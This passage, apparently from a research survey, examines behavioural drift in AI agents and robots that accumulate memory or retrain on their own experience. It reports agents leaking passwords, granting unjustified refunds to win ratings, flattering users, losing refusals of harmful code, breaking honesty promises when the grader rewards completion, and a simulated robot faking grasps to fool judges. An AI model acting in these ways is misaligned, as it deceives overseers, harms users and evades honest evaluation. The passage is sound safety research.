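Both sides of the comparison must use the same situation. In the invented replay of the pill-box decision, the robot took the neighbour's box in 95 of 100 runs with the note in its memory and in 4 of 100 without it. The visit that produced the note therefore raised this tendency by 91 percentage points, even if the older man only asked for his pills once. A robot whose rate stays at 4 in 100 all year has not drifted, although it may still take the wrong box.

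Four other changes can look like drift to someone who only watches the machine:

| Change | Example | How it differs from drift |
|---|---|---|
| Changing environment | The robot fetches more medicine because its owner has fallen ill | If it receives last year's requests again, it acts as it did last year |
| Wanted personalisation | It looks for the tablets in the bathroom because its owner told it to | Someone entitled to decide chose the new behaviour |
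| Loss of skill | It can no longer open a drawer that it used to open | It tries and fails, whereas a robot that has drifted could still do the old thing but tends not to |
| Deliberate tampering | A burglar plants a note saying that visitors may have the door key | An attacker chose the change |

Personalisation is the hardest of these to separate from drift. A company may want its customer-service agent to learn from ratings and still object when the agent learns to hand out refunds. The refunds count as drift because the company chose only how the agent would learn. The definition also covers improvements that nobody chose, such as an agent becoming warier of strange websites.

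*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" for a different problem, in which stored knowledge gradually becomes less accurate. It proposes to estimate this by comparing the memory's embedding with that of an accurate reference record. This doesn't measure changes in behaviour, because a false note has no effect if the system never retrieves it, and a true note can make behaviour worse, as the note about the heart pills did. The distance between embeddings is also only a rough guide to danger. "The man's heart pills" and "the neighbour's heart pills" would probably have similar embeddings, although the difference between them put a man in hospital.

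### How a memory changes a decision

The simplest way stored memories change behaviour is through retrieval from the wrong context. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's records because they resemble the question, and includes them in its reply. All the notes are accurate, and no single step of storing or retrieving them has failed.

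Stored facts can also become outdated. In one test case, an email thread contained a corrected postcode, but the agent used the old one from its memory. Robots face this problem constantly because people move things.

Summaries can add claims that nobody made. In one case, an employee was promised £15,000 in severance pay in one email, and somebody else was promised £25,000 in another. The summary recorded these as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Repeated summarising can also make a preference seem stronger or weaker than it was. A robot might turn "he didn't want coffee this afternoon" into "he avoids coffee in the afternoon", and later into "he doesn't drink coffee".

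A model also treats stored cases as examples to follow. If its memory contains a task similar to the current one, the model tends to repeat what it did before, particularly if the earlier attempt is recorded as successful.

Finally, a growing memory may dilute safety instructions. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 100 of them are an instruction never to reveal passwords. Adding 20,000 tokens of harmless notes reduces the instruction from 10% of the text to less than 0.5%. The influence of text on a model does not depend only on its length, so experiments are needed to find out whether this matters.

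### The Enron emails and the fixed probes

Al-Tawaha and colleagues first gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. As the agent worked through them in order, its total number of unsafe replies kept rising. The total also rose for an agent without memory, so the rise alone does not show that accumulating memory was the cause. A running total can only go up, and the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

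The agents with memory did worse than the one without on the same emails, but these curves could not show how much of the growth over time came from memory. The team therefore made snapshots, which are saved copies of the system at one moment, and tested each with the same 40 fixed inputs, called probes. For each snapshot, the team reset the agent and replayed a stream of messages from the start, going 200 messages further each time. The agent could not store the probes, so the testing did not alter its memory.

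Each probe went to the same model twice, once with the memory and once without. The team blamed the memory for an unsafe reply only if the reply without memory was safe and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Unsafe replies included leaks of private information and promises that the agent had no authority to make. If $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 when memory design $a$ causes an unsafe reply to probe $x$ after $\ell$ messages, and 0 otherwise, the measured rate over the set of probes $\mathcal{T}$ is

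$$q_a(\ell)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in \mathcal{T}}U_a(x,\ell)$$

Because the probes are the same at every $\ell$, a rise in $q_a$ cannot come from changes in the incoming mail.

The team tested eight memory designs. Three were plain stores, one holding everything, one holding recent messages and one holding long-term records. The other five were the published designs Generative Agents, MemoryBank, Self-Controlled Memory, MemGPT and MemTree. The test data were Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories and one for a university registrar.

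On the invented streams, designs that searched broadly through old material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 probes. The design that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long the agent had been running. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original words. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, but they also rose, and the designs ranked the same. Most of the rise remained after the messages were shuffled, so content mattered more than order. MemTree, which arranges its memories in a tree, was more sensitive to order than the others.

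The team chose the main probes because at least one memory design had failed on them in a pilot, so these rates do not estimate how often memory causes harm in ordinary use. The rates also rose on randomly chosen messages, but from a lower level.

The rates are also too high even for these probes. A language model judged the replies, and a person then checked 855 pairs of replies. The model had flagged memory as at fault in 161 pairs, but the person agreed with only 81 of those flags and found no cases the model had missed. If half of the flags are false throughout, a reported rate of 0.4 means a true rate of 0.2.

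Some of these false alarms could become more common as the memory fills, although the team argues that they raise the whole curve equally and so cannot create an upward trend. In these cases, the judge claimed that a reply had leaked another person's details when those details appeared only in the retrieved memory, and a fuller memory contains more people to confuse. The judge was more accurate on the Enron messages, where the rise was smaller, so the evidence that a trend exists is stronger than the evidence for how steep it is on the invented streams.

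### OpenClaw and the forgotten password rule

The second half of the study tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to files, the command line and online services, and a similar platform called SecLaw. Both store memories as ordinary text files. The team placed unique made-up passwords in the agents' working environments. To avoid relying on a fallible judge, they then used a program to search the agents' replies, the files they wrote and their tool-use records for those exact strings.

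In a typical probe, the agent has already written a program that checks whether some services are running and left itself a note about the procedure. Later, the user asks it to run the check. The agent is allowed to read a file containing a password to do the job, but should never print the password. The team kept the note the same and varied only how many tokens of harmless exchanges with a software developer surrounded it (0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000).

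The four models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4. In all seven combinations of model and platform tested, the agents exposed passwords more often as the memory grew. Haiku got worse fastest and Opus slowest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, so the platform mattered as well as the model. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

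There were only 20 probes, so each one accounts for five percentage points. The team offers two explanations for the rise: the added material dilutes the safety instructions, or handling passwords looks routine after thousands of lines about configurations and services. All the added material was about software development, so the results do not separate these explanations. Adding 20,000 tokens about gardening instead would have helped, because if the agent still leaked just as many passwords, length alone would be the likelier cause.

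### Copying past successes and failures

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents imitate their own records. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong.

One of the three agents tested planned a car's path through recorded traffic scenes. With a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, it planned an acceptable path in 40.5% of 2,000 test scenes. When it also stored every attempt it made, its success rate fell to 32.5%. When it added only attempts close to the correct answer, the rate rose to 50.9%. A deployed car would have no correct answers to compare its attempts with. When a language model chose which attempts to keep, the rate was 37.0%, lower than with the fixed memory alone.

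The car-planning model's weights stayed the same throughout, so replacing its memory with the original 180 examples would undo the damage. The size of the effect depends on the task. For an agent that detects attacks on networked devices, storing everything made almost no difference to accuracy (60.0% against 60.3%).

Deleting a bad lesson from such a memory may not remove it for good. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a stored rule guides an action, the system records the action, and a later summary of the records produces the rule again. A robot with the rule "pills are in the kitchen" will go to the kitchen whenever someone asks for pills. If someone deletes the rule but the records of those trips remain, the robot can infer the rule from them again.

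One study compared memories that kept records of past attempts, rules drawn from those attempts, or both, over ten rounds of updates while the model's weights stayed fixed. The tasks were online shopping, science exercises and household chores, all simulated, with no robot involved. On the science tasks, keeping both records and rules made some agents worse, but not all. With Llama-4-Scout, an agent that kept both completed 7.2% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% with records alone and 9.4% for a baseline agent without such a memory. With Gemma-4-31B, keeping both gave the best result of any method, 56.3%. The study also found a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which is indirect evidence that one rule led to the next but does not prove it.

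### One refund at round 60

Imitation becomes more dangerous when the recorded success is a high customer rating rather than a job done properly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a customer-service agent serve simulated customers for 100 rounds and store the results. Every ten rounds, they tested it on the same ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs recorded that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unjustified refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

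Someone monitoring this agent for gradual decline would have found nothing for 50 rounds. But the published curve covers only one model doing one kind of job, tested with ten queries, so it shows that a single experience can change an agent's behaviour but not how often this happens.

The same team ran a larger test without the gradual build-up. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a ready-made history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, a model that had been praised for calming patients told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of the cases, and never did so without the memory.

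In a separate experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds distilling strategies from its own attempts at ordinary programming problems. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded. The team compared the agent only with and without the strategies, so it is unclear whether the advice in them weakened the refusals or any long text about programming would have done the same. Other experiments in the paper changed the model's weights, which is a different cause of drift.

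Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test with 40 prepared cases on 11 newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses:

| Field | Ten models, without memory | Ten models, with memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% | 0% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% | 0% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% | 0% |
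| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% | 0% |

The customer service and medicine results closely match the original ones. The sales results are less useful because most models behaved badly in many of the cases before they had any memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the shortcut, so a model can read such a history without imitating it.

The replication is not fully independent, since some of the same researchers worked on both papers. Its only judge was a language model, and it did not repeat the 100-round run, so the evidence for the sudden collapse still comes only from the original experiment. The histories in both sets of 40 cases were written for the test, so they show what models do with a misleading memory but not how often agents create one themselves. The same limit applies to *MemEvoBench* (2026), where removing a prepared, corrupted memory sharply reduced unsafe answers.

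Liu and colleagues also found a case of beneficial drift. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote the file containing their own core instructions. The team then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each model 30 times with hidden or deceptive instructions on web pages. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model, from 7 to 4 for another, and by one for each of the other two. The improvement probably came from what the agents had read, since about a third of the site's 100 most popular posts were about safety. An agent that spent two days among people who mocked caution might have become easier to attack.

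### Preferences that leak into other tasks

A stored preference can be accurate and harmless and still affect an unrelated task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When the user asks an agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". Users often don't look at such settings before the agent acts.

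The team built 105 professional scenarios and tested each one with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's private life, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then counted how many of the important settings changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. If $r_b$ is the share that changed with the biased memories and $r_n$ the share that changed with the neutral ones, the measure of drift is

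$$\Delta=r_b-r_n$$

If thrifty memories worsen three of a tool's four important settings and neutral memories worsen one, then $\Delta$ is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. Subtracting the neutral result removes the effect of having more text in the context. The tests of OpenClaw and the coding agent could not remove this effect.

Across eight models, biased memories worsened results in between 38% and 83% of the settings, and neutral memories in between 5% and 12%. The effect persisted when three widely used memory systems stored and retrieved the memories. These systems often dropped the context in which the user had expressed a preference. For example, "skims novels on holiday" could become "prefers speed", and the model was then unlikely to notice that the preference was irrelevant.

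Dabas and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case stress test. An automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible, and it could match the wording of the memories to the names of the settings. When the team gave each scenario memories written for a different one, $\Delta$ fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Matching words therefore accounted for more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

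The team also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Biased memories shifted that activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or thrifty. When the team reversed the shift, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases that had gone wrong. At least in this model, a memory about the user's holiday reading acts somewhat like an instruction.

The memories in this experiment were in place from the start, so nothing accumulated over time. The experiment measures how strongly a given memory can change behaviour. Predicting drift in actual use would also require knowing how often users' memories contain such preferences when they request tasks that those preferences could spoil.

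### Figures that come only from simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses a simulation of 847 workflows and reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in groups of agents that have drifted, and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The simulation's rules also determined which answers counted as correct. Both figures therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions, not from observations of agents at work, and the paper calls the losses "projected".

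Some of Rath's results also fit poorly with Al-Tawaha and colleagues' measurements. In Rath's simulation, agents with explicit long-term memory were more stable than those without, and regular summarising cut drift by about half. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more unsafe replies with long-term memory, and the rates were generally higher in designs that retrieved summaries. Both results could be right because the studies define failure differently, but only Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested models with real memory systems.

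The other experiments simulated only the agent's surroundings. Shao and colleagues simulated the customers, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* set its household chores in a text world. In both, a real model used a real memory to choose its actions.

### From text files to robot arms

PHILIA, the system of readable notes described in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, takes its memory from OpenClaw. The robot maker Astribot published the design in July 2026 and runs it on its S1 robots. In one demonstration, a user had told PHILIA that he usually has sandwiches and espresso for breakfast, and it later used this memory to guide a robot's task. The user wanted this personalisation, but it shows that a stored sentence can change what a physical robot does.

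A gateway program on the robot sits between the memory and the motors and offers a fixed list of capabilities, such as observing the scene, going to a named place or running a trained manipulation skill. The language model can only request items from this list. Before passing on a request, the system checks that the user has permission, asks for confirmation where necessary, and makes sure the robot is ready. Separate software on the robot handles balance, movement and real-time safety, and only one task at a time may move the robot.

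This arrangement blocks several kinds of harm. A note such as "he likes things done fast" cannot directly increase the speed of an arm. Old notes, however many there are, cannot give the robot a skill that is missing from the list or remove the permission check, because ordinary software enforces both. This is an advantage over a safety rule written as text, which might have less influence on the model as the memory grows.

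The gateway does not check whether a valid request is sensible. If the user asks for breakfast for a guest who cannot eat wheat, and the system retrieves the user's own preference for sandwiches, the robot will pick up a sandwich correctly and put it in front of the guest. In the pill-box case, a confirmation step would help much more if the robot asked "Shall I bring the box marked with your neighbour's name?" than if it asked "Shall I bring your pills?" In general, the gateway limits how the robot moves, while memory influences which object it takes, for whom and when.

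Some of the mechanisms found in software should therefore carry over to PHILIA. It interprets requests with Claude Opus 4.6, which exposed more passwords as OpenClaw's memory grew, though it got worse more slowly than the other models. Retrieval from the wrong context, over-general preferences and imitation all affect the choice of action, which happens before the gateway. Dilution may be weaker, because PHILIA searches its notes and reads only the relevant parts, whereas Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe their OpenClaw agents as reading the files directly.

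A robot can also check a memory by looking again, which an email agent cannot do. *BetaMem* uses a stored location only as a lead, so if the memory records a key in a drawer, the robot goes to the drawer and checks. This works well for outdated facts about where things are, but less well for facts that a camera cannot see, such as whose pills are in an unmarked box or whether last month's instruction still applies.

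The number of people around the robot probably also affects how often it mixes them up. The medical stream produced many mix-ups because 13 patients' stories overlapped in one memory. A robot in a care home would have much the same problem, while one serving a single household has fewer people to mix up.

None of this evidence gives a rate of drift for robots. PHILIA's quantitative tests covered 483 spoken or written requests, and the best models matched 89% to 94% of the robot requests to the right capability. The tests did not vary the memory, so they do not show whether memory causes drift. *Learning to Live* calls its system's long-term reliability an open question. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), which describes another memory system for robots, leaves controlled tests of long-term operation to future work.

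No one appears to have published an experiment in which a physical robot accumulated memories over weeks while researchers repeated the same tests and compared its actions with those of an identical robot without the memories. The closest to a test on a moving machine is Xiong and colleagues' study of a planning agent, which chose paths through recorded traffic but did not steer a car.

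## How training on experience changes the model itself

A note in a robot's memory affects a decision only if the system retrieves it, and an engineer who finds a bad note can delete it. Training on experience changes the model's weights, which are used in every decision, and nobody can search them to find what the model learned wrongly. Even deliberate training can cause behavioural drift. A company that trains its robots to fold boxes better may also unintentionally change how they behave around people.

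### From a day's work to new weights

Robots record their attempts at a job. People or programs select which attempts to use and score each one. A training program then updates the model's weights to make it more likely to repeat the actions that scored well, and the developer releases the new weights to the robots.

A reviewer can easily teach the model a wrong lesson when scoring clips. Suppose a reviewer watches the robot fetch a pill box and hand it over without dropping it. The reviewer marks the clip as a success, because nothing in it shows that the pills belong to a neighbour. Training on that clip would make every robot that gets the update slightly more likely to take whatever box it finds on the kitchen shelf.

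Developers organise this process in three main ways: online learning on a single robot, fleet learning across many robots, and periodic retraining. With online learning, the update can stay in the home. *Beyond Tasks* mentions Sony's robot dog AIBO, whose learning mechanisms changed its behaviour over time. Figure advertises fleet learning for its humanoids. In periodic retraining, a vendor gathers data from customers or paid testers and then ships a new version. iRobot used its testers' images to improve object recognition, and 1X's plan to improve NEO with recordings from customers' homes seems similar.

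Fleet learning and periodic retraining overlap, since a vendor can retrain on its whole fleet's data once a quarter. For safety, the important difference is the delay between producing a new version and installing it on the robots. AgiBot's LIFE uses none of these methods while it runs.

### Learning from attempts and corrections

Two-armed robots trained by the American company Physical Intelligence improved through practice at folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). The robots attempted each task, and people labelled every attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

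The team then trained a second model to estimate how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for attempts that would fail. If $V(o_t)$ is minus the estimated number of remaining steps at time $t$, the advantage of the next $N$ steps is

$$A_t=V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)-N$$

Suppose the estimate is 100 steps, and ten steps later it is 80. The advantage is $-80+100-10=10$, so the robot did better than expected. If it had instead dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 120, the advantage would be $-30$.

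The robot's own model was trained on both good and bad actions, each with a text label marking its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works, the system always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that went well before. The experts' corrections were all automatically labelled positive, on the assumption that the experts were right.

The final model more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures, compared with a version that had not practised on the robots. When a T-shirt lay in a certain position, the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice of 600 attempts each, without any corrections from experts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

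Improvement wasn't always steady. In box assembly, completions per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. A vendor that released every new version automatically would have made its customers' robots slower at this task until the next version.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model while robots were using it. Sixteen of AgiBot's two-armed robots worked on eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes, and people stepped in when necessary. A central server trained one shared model on all the recordings and sent new weights to the robots every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time, the model's average score was 0.95. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the version that had learned only from earlier recordings.

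"Success rate" is a slightly generous term for the paper's figure of 0.95. Each long task is scored as an average over its steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that the robots completed 91% of these tasks.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet that needs less human help. People provided demonstrations and corrections for the initial training, but afterwards they only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the failure and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more often on what the robots had done at those moments. When 96 robots learned to package a phone, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (from 95 to 118 out of 120 trials). None of the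 robots used in these trials had supplied training data.

With this method, each robot sent a 1.58 GB record of a phone-packaging attempt about every four minutes. A home robot that learned at the same rate would upload nearly 24 GB an hour, mostly pictures of the home.

All three projects measured the robots' success at the tasks they were trained on, so the figures don't show whether the robots kept other useful behaviour, such as slowing down near a child.

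### One weight and two tasks

An update can erase an old behaviour even if the new data has nothing to do with it. A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show why. Its error, or loss, on the old task is $w^2$, so it performs that task perfectly at $w=0$. Its loss on the new task is $(w-1)^2$. Training on the new task repeatedly moves the weight a small distance in the direction that reduces this loss. With a step size of 0.1,

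$$w\leftarrow w-0.1\times 2(w-1)=0.8w+0.2$$

The weight starts at 0, and five steps move it to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. The new loss falls from 1 to 0.11, while the old loss rises from 0 to 0.45. The calculation did not include the old loss, so nothing limited its rise. Researchers have studied this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s.

A common remedy is to keep training on old examples along with the new ones. The total loss is then $w^2+(w-1)^2$, which is smallest at $w=0.5$, where the loss on each task is 0.25. The developer can give the old task more protection by multiplying its loss by a number $\lambda$. The total is then smallest at $w=1/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda=4$ gives $w=0.2$, which lowers the loss on the old task to 0.04 but raises the loss on the new task to 0.64.

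A real model has billions of weights and often doesn't have to compromise. If we add a second weight $v$ that affects only the new situation, the old loss is still $w^2$ but the new one becomes $(w+v-1)^2$. The model can now do both tasks perfectly, with $w=0$ and $v=1$. Training on both tasks finds this solution, but training on the new task alone changes both weights equally and ends near $w=v=0.5$, with an old loss of 0.25. Old examples therefore matter even when a model has plenty of room for new skills, because they determine which weights the training changes.

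Robot developers use several versions of this remedy. Wang and colleagues mixed older recordings with the new ones throughout. While the robots learned from their own work, the team also froze the part of the model that interprets images and language, and updated only the part that generates movements. Amin and colleagues started each round of training from the original model instead of the latest version, which they found useful for avoiding drift. This prevents small changes from building up over many rounds, although a single round can still damage the model.

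Mixing old examples into new training data preserves only the behaviour those examples show. If a company has thousands of recordings of its robot folding shirts but none of it refusing a dangerous request, adding those recordings will do little to preserve the refusals.

### Refusals that wear away

The evidence that further training weakens safety behaviour comes from language models and software agents, not robots. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, but less.

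In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model therefore seems to have learned something broader from the apparent deceit than how to write bad code.

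People chose the training data in both studies, but Shao and colleagues tested models that had produced their own. Under a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results, which a program checks. One coding model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious software before this training and 1 afterwards. A more general model gave safe responses to 256 of 400 harmful requests before training and 238 afterwards.

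The second drop is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because all four Absolute-Zero models became less safe on every benchmark the team used. These models also had rather weak safeguards at the start, when even the coding model refused fewer than a third of the malicious requests. The results may therefore not apply to a model with thorough safety training.

Another agent learned to use a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. After this training, it completed something unsafe in 55.3% of risky tasks, up from 39.5%. On tasks involving phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The trained agent also edited a frightening image into a video meant to scare people, which it had refused to do before.

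According to Shao and colleagues, safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This is to be expected from the one-weight example if the training includes no refusals. The team tested two of the models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually, whereas the customer-service agent whose stored memory led it to hand out refunds had changed suddenly. Brief safety training afterwards brought the general model back up to 251 safe responses, recovering most of the loss.

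### Approval as a training signal

Chatbot developers use people's reactions to score answers, so a model can learn to produce whatever people like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

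The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings have a share $s$ of the total weight, the two answers score

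$$0.7(1-s)+0.4s=0.7-0.3s\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5(1-s)+0.8s=0.5+0.3s$$

Training favours the frank answer as long as $s$ is below one third. Above that, it favours flattery, although the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal by the same margin as before.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem, but some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". The company released the update anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare their reactions. Those tests relied on users' approval, as the new reward had, so they were poorly suited to detecting that the model had learned to please people too much.

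The flattery was behavioural drift because it was an unintended result of the reward OpenAI chose. It also affected far more people than drift in one user's stored memory would. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and most of those who received the update had not given any of the ratings that caused the drift.

*Beyond Tasks* proposes that companion robots learn from their owners' praise and corrections, though it doesn't report an experiment. People find this a natural way to teach, but it could produce the same fault. If the older man praises his robot whenever it leaves him in peace, his praise may gradually teach it to stop reminding him to take his tablets.

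Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weak evidence about the effects of training on experience, though people often cite it as an early example of a machine corrupted by its users. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Some of these were copies, because users could tell Tay to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the system but did not publish a technical account of how Tay learned, and its weights may not have changed at all.

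### Models that aim at the grader

A model can also learn to work out what the scoring process rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

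The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

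The team used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run aimed at capabilities:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. The model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little or no such trend.

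The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the invented documents. Documents saying that the grader valued completion therefore changed its behaviour little, while those saying that the grader valued honesty made it much more honest. This is not reassuring, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded.

OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, which had received no safety training. Most of the tests involved programming, where training gives models clear clues about how graders score them. The study shows that this kind of training can increase reward-seeking, but it does not show how common reward-seeking is among released models or in other kinds of work.

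Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which training on obvious cheating made models behave badly in unrelated situations. Developers can partly prevent this spread by permitting the cheating in the training instructions, so that it no longer conflicts with what they asked for.

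A robot's grader may be a person watching video or a program checking camera images. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot on people's judgements of short clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Training rewarded whatever looked right, so the robot could learn this trick without any beliefs about its judges. A model that can reason about its grader could find such tricks deliberately, and might behave well only when it expects to be scored.

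### A frozen robot in a changing home

These results suggest an advantage of permanently fixing a robot's weights at the factory. Its response to any given situation would then stay the same, provided that its software and memory did too. But Wang and colleagues point out that real-world deployment "is not a fixed test distribution", since robots keep meeting new objects, tasks and rare failures that their training didn't cover.

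As an invented example, suppose a robot misreads 1% of pill boxes in the old packaging and 20% of those in a new design. While every box has the old design, its error rate is 1%. Once 30% of boxes have the new one, the rate is

$$0.7\times 1\%+0.3\times 20\%=6.7\%$$

The robot now makes nearly seven times as many mistakes, but it hasn't drifted, because it treats each kind of box as it always did. Something similar could happen when the older man starts using a walking frame, or when his daughter visits with a crawling baby.

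Freezing a robot's weights also preserves the faults it had when it left the factory. Without further training, the phone-packaging robots would have kept failing about one attempt in five. Refusing to correct a known fault would be hard to defend in a robot that handles medicine, and a maker can already be liable under EU product liability law for not supplying a safety update when it could have done so.

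Many changes to a robot's behaviour can be made while its model's weights stay frozen. The robot can read in a note that the tablets are now in the bathroom, and a fixed rule can make it stop when it can't read a label. These measures are easier to inspect and undo than training, so it makes sense to try them first. They work less well when the robot lacks a skill. A note won't enable a model to recognise a crawling baby if it has never learned what one looks like, and a robot that stops whenever it is unsure may soon be of little use to a frail owner.

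The case for continued learning is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify releasing every update immediately. New pill packaging spreads over months, which leaves time to retrain a model and test it before release. Amin and colleagues trained in batches for convenience, but the pause between batches also gives a maker time to notice that a new version is worse, much more than if new weights went out every 50 training steps. A robot that trains itself at home could adapt to the walking frame within days and keep its recordings in the house, but its maker couldn't test the new weights before they controlled an arm.

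## Detecting and reversing behavioural drift

Delaying the release of new weights helps a maker little unless it can tell whether the new version behaves worse. The owner of a robot that has collected notes for a year has the same problem, even if the robot's weights never changed. In both cases, someone has to compare the robot's behaviour at two times under the same conditions, then decide what to do if it has worsened.

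### Comparing snapshots

A tester can adapt the method Al-Tawaha and colleagues used on their email agents by saving the robot's weights and software version, as well as its memory, in each snapshot. If the robot chooses the wrong pill box in 2% of probes in January and 5% in June, it may have drifted.

Running the June snapshot again without its memory shows whether the memory is responsible. If the weights have changed too, the tester can pair each snapshot's weights with the other's memory. If January's weights with June's memory fail 5% of the time, while June's weights with January's memory fail 2%, the memory is the likely cause. If both pairings fail 2% of the time and only the complete June snapshot fails 5%, the problem comes from the combination of June's weights and memory, and a tester who checked them separately would miss it.

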